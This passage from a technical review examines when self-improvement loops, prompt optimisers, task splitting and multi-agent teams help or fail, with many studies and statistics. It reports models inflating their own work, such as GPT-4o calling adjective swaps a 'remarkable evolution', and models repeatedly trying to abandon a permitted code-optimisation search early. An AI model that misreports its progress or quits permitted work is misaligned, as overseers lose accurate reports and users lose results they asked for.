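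The order of the tasks mattered even more. WebArena is a set of 812 browsing tasks, and easier ones tend to come first in its default order. In that order, ReasoningBank raised average success from 54.8% to 56.3%, a gain that could be chance (p = 0.23). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, success fell to 4.5 points below that of the agent without memory. The test had no separate held-out set, but the agent attempted each task before writing a lesson about it, so it could not have memorised that task's answer.

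The model writing the lessons did not know what the agent could do, which was part of the problem. It often recommended programming interfaces, although the agent could only use a browser. Giving this model the scoring rules, error messages from the website and clearer instructions recovered 31% of the loss on shuffled tasks, but the agent still did worse than it had with no memory.

### When results change but the artifact does not

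An apparent collapse may come from the particular run rather than the latest edit. In *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) optimised workflows that assign roles to several copies of one model and specify what each copy passes on. A judge inside the loop, either the same model or GPT-5.5, compared outputs and gave feedback for the next version. For the final measurements, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each compared a workflow's output with the model's output without a workflow, and did so three times.

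The workflows' results often reversed from one round to the next. When the original model performed every role, 22% to 32% of steps, depending on edit size, took a workflow from at least five wins out of six to at most one, or the reverse. Small edits were not clearly safer, and edit size had almost no correlation with the change in results. Reversals still occurred when GPT-5.5 replaced the judge inside the loop.

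In one case, two consecutive rounds used byte-identical workflows, the same prompt and the same recorded random seed. The first run finished and won all six comparisons. In the second, the agent repeatedly checked the same log file until the software stopped it, and that run lost all six. The six verdicts in each round are about a single output, so they can show whether judges disagree but not how the workflow would do if the agent ran it again.

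These reversals also concern each newly proposed workflow. The system's main procedure separately keeps the best workflow so far, so a bad proposal need not replace a good one. But the record of the best workflow can only improve, so luck alone can raise it. Within 20 rounds, 11 of the 12 tasks had at least one workflow that won all six comparisons. A system that never improved, but whose workflows each had a one-in-eight chance of winning all six, would be expected to reach the same count. Luck is probably not the whole explanation, because a stronger optimiser reached successful workflows much earlier, but Lee and colleagues would need to run the retained workflows repeatedly to separate luck from real improvement.

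### Does a validation check steady the loop?

Scoring each change before accepting it protects a loop from obvious failures, such as the longest prompts in the deep-research experiment, which GEPA rejected. However, the quality of the comparison limits this protection.

Pythia already had a check of this kind when its results began to swing. If a rewrite had a lower development F1 than the previous round's prompt, the program returned to that earlier prompt and showed the failed one to the optimiser as an example to avoid. The check was weak because it relied on about six positive cases and compared each prompt with the previous round's rather than the best so far. After a bad round, the next prompt could therefore pass with a low F1.

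Comparing every candidate with the best so far removes that second weakness, but can leave a loop stuck. Hogan and colleagues tested a simple loop that changes one model design at a time and keeps the change only if the score improves. On a traffic-forecasting task, 50 rounds produced an average error of 0.0278, while a single attempt by the same language model did better, at 0.0269. The researchers attribute this to the loop's starting point, which limited the designs it could reach through successive improvements. They ran the comparison only once, but it shows that a loop can settle on a poor result even without a lucky score locking it in.

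Small validation sets are also unreliable for choosing when to stop. Ullah and colleagues scored every step of their labelled run on the 40 validation tasks and the 80 test tasks. Validation success peaked at step 11, where test success was 51%, but test success peaked one step later, at 56%. When they drew sets of 20 and 60 tasks from the same pool, the best step was different again for each set.

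Their alternative is to stop when the suggestions no longer reveal new gaps. At each step, SelfOp calculates the share p̂ of its K selected suggestions that are "hard". It compares this with a noise floor p₀, the share that still looks new after a run has levelled off:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / K).

The researchers estimated p₀ as 0.073 from ten earlier runs. With seven suggestions, one new gap gives a z of about 0.7 and two give about 2.2. The loop stops when the three-step rolling value of z stays below 1 for three steps in a row. In the labelled run, this rule selected step 8, which had 55% success on the test tasks.

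Ullah and colleagues present this as 4 points better than choosing by validation score, but the difference is only about three tasks out of 80, from one optimisation run. A more cautious reading is that the skill had largely levelled off by step 8, and the later steps differed too little to rank on either set. The rule would still save money, since testing all the steps on 80 tasks cost $1,400. However, it depends partly on validation data, because the researchers used validation scores to find where the ten earlier runs levelled off.

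### What separates the steadier loops

SkillForge had no validation check to reject bad edits, yet its held-out results improved in every round from all three starting points, most likely because each edit was based on many cases. SkillForge combined failures from a batch of tickets, looked for recurring causes and instructed the optimiser to preserve instructions that already worked. Each round also used new tickets, so the loop could not keep adjusting the skill to the same few cases.

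The less stable loops often acted on much less evidence. Pythia repeatedly corrected its prompt using about six cases of brain fog, and the early version of SelfOp could adopt a rule because of a single failed task. The memory methods write lessons from one attempt at a time, which then influence later attempts. In each case, a change that suited a few examples could affect many others before the loop had enough evidence to detect any harm.

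These systems also differ in their tasks, models and scoring, so comparing them cannot prove that the amount of evidence made the difference. The case is stronger for the size of the selection set, which Hu and Tang varied separately.

Requiring wider agreement before each edit does not always help. When Ullah and colleagues raised the required support from 20% to 40% of tasks in a batch, test success fell from 48% to 35%, because too few suggestions survived to improve the skill. Doubling the batch to 32 tasks also gave 35%, because the vulnerabilities in the larger batches varied so much that the suggestions they shared were too general to be useful.

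## Can a model that runs its own loop tell when to stop?

The loops described so far follow a fixed program, but some developers let a language model decide what to test, what to keep and when to finish. These models differ greatly in when they stop, and there is little evidence so far that any of them stops at the right point.

### Six models rewriting their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools for rewriting their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. In each round, the model drafted a new prompt and held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft. It then either committed the draft as the next version or declared that no further change would help. There was no external score, so the model wrote its own test questions and judged the answers.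 Most runs had a limit of 20 versions.

Stroganov tested each model under three instructions. One set no goal and allowed the model to do nothing. Another asked the model to make itself happier, and the third asked it to create a better version of itself and let the model define "better". Each combination ran three times, for a total of 54 runs.

| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Average final version | Test conversations per version | Drafts rejected |
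|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 14.1 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 18.4 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 5.0 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 2.7 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | 5.3 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 2.8 | 3.6% |

Both Claude models stopped in every run, usually within three versions. GPT-4o stopped in only 11% of its runs. Stroganov let one of the other GPT-4o runs continue past the usual limit, and it reached 101 versions without stopping (the table lists it as 20 versions).

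The evidence that careful testing leads a model to stop is mixed. The Claude models also tested each version more and rejected far more of their drafts, but the other four models don't fit that pattern well. Gemini-3 Pro rejected 44% of its drafts and stopped twice, while Grok-4 rejected 18% and stopped six times. Rejecting drafts and stopping also aren't independent measures, because a model that keeps rejecting its own drafts has little reason to continue.

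Stroganov concludes that stopping depends mainly on the model and much less on the instruction. That holds for the Claude models and GPT-4o, but the instruction mattered a great deal for the other three. Across the four non-Claude models, 9 of 12 runs stopped when there was no goal, 3 of 12 when the goal was happiness, and 1 of 12 when the goal was improvement. Each combination of model and instruction had three runs, so one different outcome changes a rate by 33 percentage points, and a technical limit cut off Grok-4's improvement runs at version 18 or 19. Still, improvement is the closest of the three conditions to what a developer asks of an optimisation loop, and four of the six models almost never stopped under it.

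### What the later versions changed

In the long GPT-4o run, version 50 was mostly version 49 with different adjectives. "Enhanced" became "Unbounded", "Adaptive" became "Dynamic" and "Innovative" became "Pioneering", but the eight-section structure did not change. GPT-4o called the change a "remarkable evolution". In a typical new version from GPT-4o's improvement runs, about 30% of the distinct words were new. The prompt in the long run mostly stayed between 200 and 300 words.

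Other models kept going in different ways. Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward". When Gemini-3 Pro was trying to become happier, it wrote a series of personas that each criticised the previous one. It returned to the same few personas every four or five versions.

To check whether such changes improved the answers, Stroganov sampled 76 comparisons from the improvement runs. In each, the model answered one of its own test questions with the old prompt and again with the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then judged the two answers without being told which prompt had produced which. It judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if the same answer won both times. Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available for this test.

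| Model | New version better | Old version better | Verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the Claude models' wins came from their first versions, which were compared with no prompt. Between them, the models made only three later changes. The six comparisons of those changes produced two wins, two losses and two verdicts that changed with the order of presentation. The audit therefore cannot show whether the Claude models stopped at the right time. To find out, someone would have to make them continue and test the versions they wrote next.

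Even a first prompt did not reliably help. Across all five models, it beat the empty prompt in 9 of 16 comparisons and lost in 5.

GPT-4o's result is hard to interpret because the position of the answer decided all 20 of the judge's verdicts. None of them agreed across the two orders, whereas about half would have if the judge had picked at random between equally good answers. Stroganov takes this as a sign that the answers had stopped changing, which is plausible given the adjective swaps, but a judge with so strong a position bias could also miss a modest improvement. The second judge in the audit, GPT-4o without a prompt, may well have the same weakness.

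GPT-5.1's new versions of its prompt lost eight comparisons and won three, and the judge tended to choose the old version's shorter, more focused answers. This is weak evidence that GPT-5.1 was making its prompt worse, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time if the answers were equally good.

### Did any model consider noise?

Stroganov also searched 631 notes in which the models explained their changes, recorded test results or declared that they were finished. The search found no note in which a model considered whether a difference between two versions might be due to chance, or described repeating a test to check. It used fixed word patterns and could have missed unusual phrasings, but noise played little part in the models' reasoning.

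The models that stopped also relied on small tests. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after its first version because it had found no clear failures in 19 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real use, a prompt that failed in 15% of cases would still pass all 19 about one time in twenty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one of its prompts from 269 words to eight over six versions. It reported that the eight-word version did no worse than the previous 50-word version on about 15 scenarios, but a test that small would miss many real losses.

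Stopping early can still be sensible when a model's tests are too weak to detect an improvement, because each further change risks harm that the model can't reliably notice. But a model that stops out of habit would produce the same record as one that correctly judged that it had nothing more to gain. The experiment has no external score, so it cannot distinguish between the two.

The six models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Claude also helped write the paper, which Stroganov discloses as a possible source of bias. The counts of versions and drafts come directly from the logs, so this concern applies more to the paper's descriptions of each model's behaviour.

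### An agent that measured its own noise

In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent control of a search that had a real score. Their system, ReASearch, can optimise prompts, programs and the code that trains machine-learning models. For prompts, the agent chooses which training examples to test and sees the full results. It can also request a prompt's average score on the selection set, but sees no other results from that set. It analyses results by writing Python code and keeps a file of lessons about what worked and failed.

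In one run on HotpotQA, the agent scored its best prompt a second time on the selection set, and it scored 4.2 points lower. The winner's curse predicts this kind of drop. The agent then wrote that it needed "consistent improvements of 3–5 points" before trusting a change. That threshold is about right. If 15% of answers change between two prompts, the standard error of the difference on 500 questions is 1.7 points, so a gain would need to be about 3.5 points, or two standard errors, to be distinguishable from noise.

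ReASearch's agents were much less cautious in other notes. On GSM8K, the agent recorded three successive improvements of 0.2 points, each equal to one question out of 500. Its best prompt was number 21, and after 13 further edits all scored lower, it noted "strong evidence of global optimum".

Luck could produce much the same record, since if all 34 prompts were equally good, the highest score would come from one of the first 21 about 62% of the time. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent abandoned a version because its score had fallen by 3 points, or two attempts out of 66. The agent warned in its notes from the same run that single runs are unreliable.

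Li and colleagues picked these examples from individual runs, so they show that an agent can check for noise, but not how often it does or whether the check improves the final prompt.

### Does giving the agent control improve the result?

Li and colleagues also compared ReASearch with GEPA. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write prompts and had the same limit on how many times they could run the model being optimised. The table gives average test accuracy over three runs.

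| Task | Test questions or tasks | Starting prompt | GEPA | ReASearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 46.0 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 81.2 | 82.1 | 83.4 |
| HotpotQA | 1,000 | 63.0 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 45 | 35.6 | 42.2 | 53.3 |

ReASearch led on all four tasks, so it probably has some real advantage. Three of the leads are under 2 points, and the one on AIME is less than half a problem out of 30. The fourth, on Terminal-Bench, is 11 points, or five tasks out of 45.

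The comparison is between two whole systems, so it cannot show that the agent's judgement about noise produced the lead. When Li and colleagues removed ReASearch's memory, accuracy fell to 49.3% on AIME and 48.2% on Terminal-Bench. When they removed Python instead, it fell to 51.3% and 51.1%. Letting the agent see individual results from the selection set lowered accuracy on AIME to about 50%. A drop would be expected if the extra detail made overfitting easier, but this one amounts to less than one problem. Li and colleagues did not test a version that could not re-run prompts, or one that had to follow a fixed acceptance rule.

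Giving the agent control also did not prevent small selection sets from exaggerating progress. In the Terminal-Bench run for which Li and colleagues published notes, the score on the 22 selection tasks rose by 36 points, from 34.8% to 71.2%. The average gain on the test tasks across all three runs was 18 points. On GSM8K, with 500 selection questions, the corresponding gains were 2.4 and 2.2 points. These comparisons are rough because the published notes cover only one run per task, but they match the effect of selection-set size that Hu and Tang measured in simpler loops.

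ReASearch also lets the agent submit a prompt other than the one with the best selection score. In one AIME run, the agent submitted a new prompt that it had never scored on the selection set. This prompt reached 52.0% on the test, compared with 49.3% for the prompt with the best selection score. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent's accumulated understanding was a better guide than the scores. But the two results differ by only four answers out of 150, from five attempts at each of 30 problems, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

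The experiments provide even less evidence about whether an agent can tell when to stop. A fixed budget limits each prompt search, and the agent chooses its final prompt afterwards. For machine-learning training, the agent has instructions never to stop. The surrounding software also inserts a warning after three evaluations without improvement, and another after seven, because Li and colleagues think an agent whose results have plateaued is unlikely to realise that it should investigate.

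### Models that stop too soon

A model can also stop while large gains remain. *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi, 2025) used language models to speed up nested loops in program code. The model proposes a change, such as running parts of a loop in parallel. A compiler then checks that the change preserves the program's result, runs the new version and reports how much faster or slower it is. The model can end the search with a command when it has no more promising changes to propose.

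The models often issued this command too early, typically after one large speedup or a series of failed proposals. Merouani and colleagues therefore let the software reject the command and prompt the model for more proposals. They tested this on 150 benchmark programs, with 40 runs each, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. After 30 proposals, the programs typically ran 2.66 times as fast as the originals. Searches that ended earlier, when the model tried to stop, came close to this speedup only if the software had already rejected at least five stop commands.

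After that, overruling the model became less useful, because the model often tried to stop again after about one more unsuccessful proposal. In 2% of cases, it kept insisting on stopping until the conversation reached its length limit. Gains also shrank as the search went on, though the average speedup still rose from 2.15 after 10 proposals to 3.06 after 75. Starting again helped too: the best of five separate 30-proposal runs typically reached 3.54, using five times as many proposals as one run.

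Stopping early was a mistake here partly because the score was reliable. It measured running time, which is what the user wants to reduce, and the compiler rejects changes that would alter the program's result. Apart from small timing errors, further proposals use computation but cannot make the best saved version worse. In a prompt loop with 24 selection examples, another round can replace a good prompt with a worse one that scored well by chance, so stopping after a large gain could be sensible there. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also an old model, and current models may not behave the same way.

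In ReASearch, a long plateau ended in a real gain. The agent's score on a task about balancing work across processors stayed near 0.21 for more than 120 turns. The agent then worked out that its code blocked a useful kind of move, and removing the restriction helped raise the score to 0.23. A rule that stopped the search after a few dozen turns without progress would have missed the gain.

Several recent systems don't let the model decide when to stop. *EnvOpt* (2026) tells its research agent to treat a first improvement as "the start, not the end", and to continue until it runs out of ideas or budget. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) tells its agent to run until someone stops it. These instructions stop the agent from quitting early, but they also keep it searching when no improvements are left to find.

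Other systems add an outside check. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), a separate audit runs after the search ends. It measures how much results vary with the random seed, then re-runs the winning configuration with new seeds to see whether its advantage exceeds that variation by a set margin. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) instead uses a statistical test to decide when to end the search.

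## When does splitting a task into smaller steps stop helping?

Splitting a task into steps lets a system check and repeat each one separately, but it also gives the system more chances to make a mistake or lose information.

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a model gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The whole task then succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If the model instead attempts each step three times and keeps the majority answer, a step fails only when at least two attempts are wrong. That happens about 0.03% of the time, so all 100 steps succeed 97% of the time.

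This gain requires both splitting and repetition, because voting on each step corrects most mistakes before the next step builds on them. If a task is split into 100 steps and each is attempted once, all 100 succeed 37% of the time, the same as one long attempt with the same error rate. If the whole task is attempted three times without splitting, at least two attempts are right only 30% of the time.

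The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a fifth of the mistakes come from steps that the model gets wrong every time, the success rate with voting falls from 97% to 80%. If all the mistakes come from such steps, voting has no effect and the rate returns to 37%.

For voting to help, the system must also be able to tell which answers agree, and the right answer must be more common than any wrong one. A program can compare two moves in a puzzle directly, but two summaries of a chapter will almost never match word for word, so another model has to decide whether they agree. Voting can make results worse when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

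Finally, each step must receive everything it needs from the earlier ones. If each of the 99 hand-offs loses an essential detail 0.5% of the time, the success rate falls from 97% to 59%. More votes can't fix this, because every attempt at the next step starts from the same incomplete information.

### A million steps without an error

The most extreme test of splitting a task into small steps used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that gives every move to a separate model call. It solved the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended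 reasoning. In earlier tests by other researchers, reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution began to fail after five or six disks.

For each move, MAKER collects answers until one of them has k more votes than any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, the vote picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The chance of solving the whole task is the chance of getting a single step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, increasing k, the required lead in votes, from two to three raises the chance of finishing a million steps without a mistake from 35% to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three.

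MAKER also discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and asks again. In the full run, the error rate rose from around one in a thousand for shorter answers to about one in ten for those beyond 700 tokens. Long answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The larger benefit was fewer steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been at most one or two such steps in the million. There were many more when the researchers allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and discarding those answers instead reduced the number.

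Some shared errors remained. One move took 18 votes to settle, because the model repeatedly misread the list of disks on one peg and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. Meyerson and colleagues found no obvious reason why this position was harder than the others. A few more steps like it could have ended the run, and the formula would not have predicted them.

The expected cost is roughly

cost ≈ c × s × k / (v × (2p − 1)),

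where c is the cost of one answer, s is the number of steps and v is the share of answers that pass the checks. The required k grows only with the logarithm of s, so a task ten times as long costs only slightly more than ten times as much.

If each call handles m steps instead of one, the cost also rises by a factor of 1/p^(m−1), where p is the reliability per step, because long sequences of moves rarely match exactly and votes accumulate slowly. At 99% reliability, ten steps per call cost 9% more than one, 100 steps cost 2.7 times as much, and 1,000 steps cost about 23,000 times as much. However, the formula assumes a ten-step call costs ten times as much as a one-step call. Every call also includes the same instructions, so handling a few steps per call could well be cheaper overall than handling one.

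The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The prompt gave the complete strategy, which is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. Beyond that strategy, each call needs only the last move and the current position of the disks, so nothing is lost between steps. Each step has one right answer, a program can compare answers exactly, and the steps are nearly equal in difficulty. Meyerson and colleagues say that they tested a model's ability to carry out a plan, and that coming up with the plan is a separate problem.

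They used multiplication to make a start on that problem. In this version, the model split each multiplication into two simpler parts, then split those again, and other model calls voted on both the proposed splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. Multiplication still has a standard method and a definite answer, so this is weak evidence about tasks such as writing a report, where nobody knows the right split in advance.

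### When the parts depend on each other

Long documents are a harder case, because the meaning of one passage can depend on another that is far away. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, studied systems that cut a long input into chunks, give each chunk to a separate model call, and have a final call combine the results. They separate three kinds of loss:

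- Task loss comes from the split itself. Even perfect notes on each chunk may omit connections between chunks.
- Aggregator loss comes from combining the notes badly.
- Model loss comes from mistakes within each chunk, which become more common as chunks get longer.

Each loss leaves a fraction of the score the system would otherwise have had, and these fractions multiply. If splitting the task keeps 90% of the ideal score, combining the results keeps 95% of that, and mistakes within chunks leave 80% of the rest, the system keeps 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 68% of the ideal score.

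Smaller chunks reduce model loss but can increase the other two kinds of loss. Xu and colleagues prove that if a single model's loss (measured as the negative logarithm of its score) grows faster than in proportion to the input's length, while the loss per chunk stays bounded, splitting must perform better once the input is long enough. The proof does not give that length. It also assumes that the loss from combining grows no faster than the number of chunks, which could fail if one call has to read the notes from hundreds of chunks.

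The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.1 70B on inputs of about 128,000 tokens. Scores are percentages, but the tasks use different measures, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Task | 1,000-token chunks | 8,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | No split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value by its key | 99 | 98 | 100 | 91 | 15 |
| Find the kth largest or smallest number | 47 | 50 | 57 | 39 | 9 |
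| Answer open questions | 44 | 56 | 63 | 41 | 56 |
| Summarise a book | 16 | 28 | 24 | 21 | 19 |
| Name a masked character in a script | 4 | 7 | 7 | 17 | 18 |

In the lookup task, the answer is in a single place, so almost any split works, and performance drops seriously only when the model reads everything at once. Finding a number, answering questions and summarising work best with medium-sized chunks. With smaller chunks, the system misses connections or combines the notes badly, and with larger ones the model makes more mistakes. Identifying a character requires evidence from the whole script, so every split tested did worse than no split.

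Overlapping the chunks did not solve this. When Xu and colleagues overlapped neighbouring 16,000-token chunks by 1,000 tokens, the score on the character task stayed at 7% and the score on open questions fell from 63% to 54%. Most of the connections lost in splitting must therefore be between passages further apart than the edges of neighbouring chunks.

Better instructions can reduce the loss from combining results. Suppose the task is to find the second smallest number, and one chunk contains 3, 5 and 40 while another contains 9 and 12. If each call returns the second smallest number in its chunk, the final call receives 5 and 12 and wrongly picks 12. If each returns its two smallest numbers, the final call receives 3, 5, 9 and 12 and can pick 5. In the experiments, another model wrote instructions of the second kind, and using them worked visibly better than giving every call the original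 question.

The best chunk size also depends on the model. GPT-4o looked up every value correctly at all lengths up to 128,000 tokens, so splitting could not improve its accuracy on that task. But on the number task, it scored only 33% at 128,000 tokens without splitting, compared with 57% for the weaker Llama model using 16,000-token chunks.

All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones handle long contexts better. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave models several unrelated competition problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Open-weight models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters became less accurate as their own earlier working filled the context. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 held up better, although the researchers tested them with at most four problems in a prompt. Splitting a task to shorten the context may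 therefore help one model but only add hand-offs for its successor.

### Which tasks gain from which kind of split?

A model can also split a task within a single response by writing out its reasoning before it answers. This chain of thought needs no hand-offs, so it is the natural comparison for splits that use separate calls. In *Select-Then-Decompose*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to compare several ways of splitting tasks. The table gives average scores over five runs.

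| Task | Answer only | Chain of thought | One step at a time | Plan, then steps in order | Plan, then parallel steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 32.8 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 90.8 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 17.1 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 52.1 | 48.0 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 83.6 | 86.2 | 89.9 | 82.5 | 84.3 |
| Story with five trivia answers | 46.5 | 49.6 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 64.3 |
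| HotpotQA | 60.3 | 63.2 | 53.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |

The methods in the last three columns use separate calls. In ReAct, the one-step-at-a-time method, the model gets the result of each step before choosing the next. In the other two, the model writes a plan first, and the last method can also run independent steps in parallel.

For mathematics, nearly all the benefit comes from writing out the reasoning. Moving the steps into separate calls raises the score by at most 2 points and usually lowers it, as we would expect when each line of a solution depends on the lines before it. The story task gains 12 to 15 points from separate calls, probably because the model can answer each trivia question separately and then write the story around the answers. Programming gains most when the model sees the result of one step before choosing the next, which fits the way people write and revise code. This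 method is not a safe default, however, because it scores 10 points lower than chain of thought on HotpotQA.

Separate calls also use many more tokens. On the story task, planning and then running the steps in order used more than ten times as many tokens as the single-response method that used the most, and the parallel version used about four times as many. In another experiment, with models of three sizes, using a larger model to carry out the steps improved accuracy much more than using a larger model to plan them.

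GPT-4o mini is an old and fairly weak model, so the size of these differences will not carry over to current systems. The link between a task's structure and the best way to split it is more likely to last, although Liu and colleagues proposed it after seeing the scores. A second test, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the answers, supported the link for writing and mathematics but not for programming, where chain of thought beat ReAct.

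### Does a team of agents beat a single agent?

Developers often split a task among a team of agents, in which one agent divides the work and others carry it out. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using the same tools and prompts and similar limits on total iterations. The study tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on each of six tasks. The table gives the average percentage score for a single agent and two of the team designs.

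| Task | Single agent | Team with a coordinator | Agents that don't communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 62 | 56 |
| Web research | 32 | 32 | 21 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 17 |
| Fixing software issues | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 28 | 35 |

Teams helped most in financial analysis, where one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third studies the effect on operations. In the crafting game, each action changes what is possible next. A single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between them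 used up the budget.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent scores about 45%. This threshold is very uncertain because it is the ratio of two regression coefficients, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.49). It also fits their own results poorly. Single agents scored between 32% and 35% on financial analysis, web research and command-line tasks, but adding a coordinator nearly doubled the score on financial analysis, left it unchanged on web research and lowered it on command-line tasks. The command-line result is weak, since each configuration was run on only 20 tasks. Whether the parts of a task can be done independently seems to matter more than the single agent's score.

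Even when a team of agents does outperform a single agent, the gain may come from extra computation, because several agents usually generate more text than one. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts. The single agents matched or beat the teams. They argue theoretically that a message between agents cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it came from, so an agent that uses its whole context perfectly gains nothing from a hand-off. Teams become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly, the same case in which Xu and colleagues found that chunks help.

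Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies for the same problem. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten one attempt by a single model. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared when the single model could answer several times and combine the answers, usually by voting. He estimates that only about 15 of those 53 leads were large enough to distinguish from noise. Teams scored on average 4.2 points below baselines that used repeated answers or a matched budget. Six of the nine studies set out to test claims about teams sceptically, so this average does not describe the whole field. Many of the teams also debated the same question instead of dividing it up.

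His own experiment shows how much accuracy a bad split can lose. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the best of four candidates. Each copy was given four facts that favoured a wrong candidate and two of the six facts that favoured the right one. After discussion, they chose correctly 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A single call given all the facts chose correctly 93% of the time and used about a thirtieth as many tokens. Every copy mentioned both of its facts favouring the right candidate in only 6% of cases. A stronger model would probably share more, but discussion could at best recover the information that a single call already had.

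### Splitting only after a failure

It is hard to know in advance whether a model can complete a task without splitting it. *ADAPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) therefore lets the model try first and splits the task only if it fails. An executor, a model that acts in the environment, attempts the whole task and reports "task completed" or "task failed". After a failure, a planner model writes a short plan, typically of three to five steps. The plan also states whether all the steps must succeed or any one is enough, as when the agent looks for a mug on the counter or in the cabinet. The system handles each step the same way, splitting it only if the executor fails, up to a fixed depth.

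The table gives success rates with GPT-3.5 on household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and crafting items from recipes (TextCraft).

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 43 | 32 | 19 |
| No split, several tries | 48 | 30 | 15 |
| Split in advance | 43 | 17 | 27 |
| Split after failure | 72 | 44 | 52 |

On WebShop, splitting every task in advance nearly halved the success rate, while splitting after failure raised it. Retrying without splitting helped little, so extra attempts do not explain the gain. The test covered only 100 shopping requests, but the other two sets of tasks showed the same pattern, with larger gaps. Prasad and colleagues also found that the executor's reports of success closely matched the true results. The method depends on this, because a task is never split if the executor wrongly reports success.

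A later system by Liu and colleagues keeps the idea but changes what happens after a failure. A model chooses a method for the task, and another call rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.7, the system retries the whole task with a different method, moving from a direct answer to reasoning in one response and then to separate calls. It allows at most three switches. About 85% of the final answers came from methods that reason within a single response, so the system seldom needed the more expensive separate calls.

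On short programs, the system scored 88.6% using 846 tokens per problem. Starting from a random method instead gave 87.2% and used more than three times as many tokens, so choosing a suitable method mainly reduced token use. Removing the confidence check lowered the score to 86.0%, a loss of about four problems out of 164, which is too small to show that the check reliably catches failures.

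## When does splitting a judgement into finer criteria stop helping?

The useful number of criteria depends on how a developer combines the verdicts. Averaging the verdicts stops improving the result once new criteria repeat the errors of the old ones. If an answer must pass every criterion, each new criterion gives the judge another chance to reject a good answer by mistake.

A narrow question can still catch errors that a broad one misses. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduces small fact-checking models, gives the example of a summary of an interview about airlines. In the summary, airlines say that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. In the interview, the expert accepted the weather excuse and rejected only the labour one. A judge assessing the whole summary could notice that the interview contains a disagreement and approve the summary, whereas a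 separate question about the weather exposes the mistake. Separate verdicts also show an optimiser what to fix, which may be why comments on each part of the score led to better held-out results than a single number did in the deep-research experiment.

### When every criterion must pass

Suppose that a judge wrongly fails a good answer on any one criterion with probability f, and that these mistakes are independent. A good answer then passes all m criteria with probability

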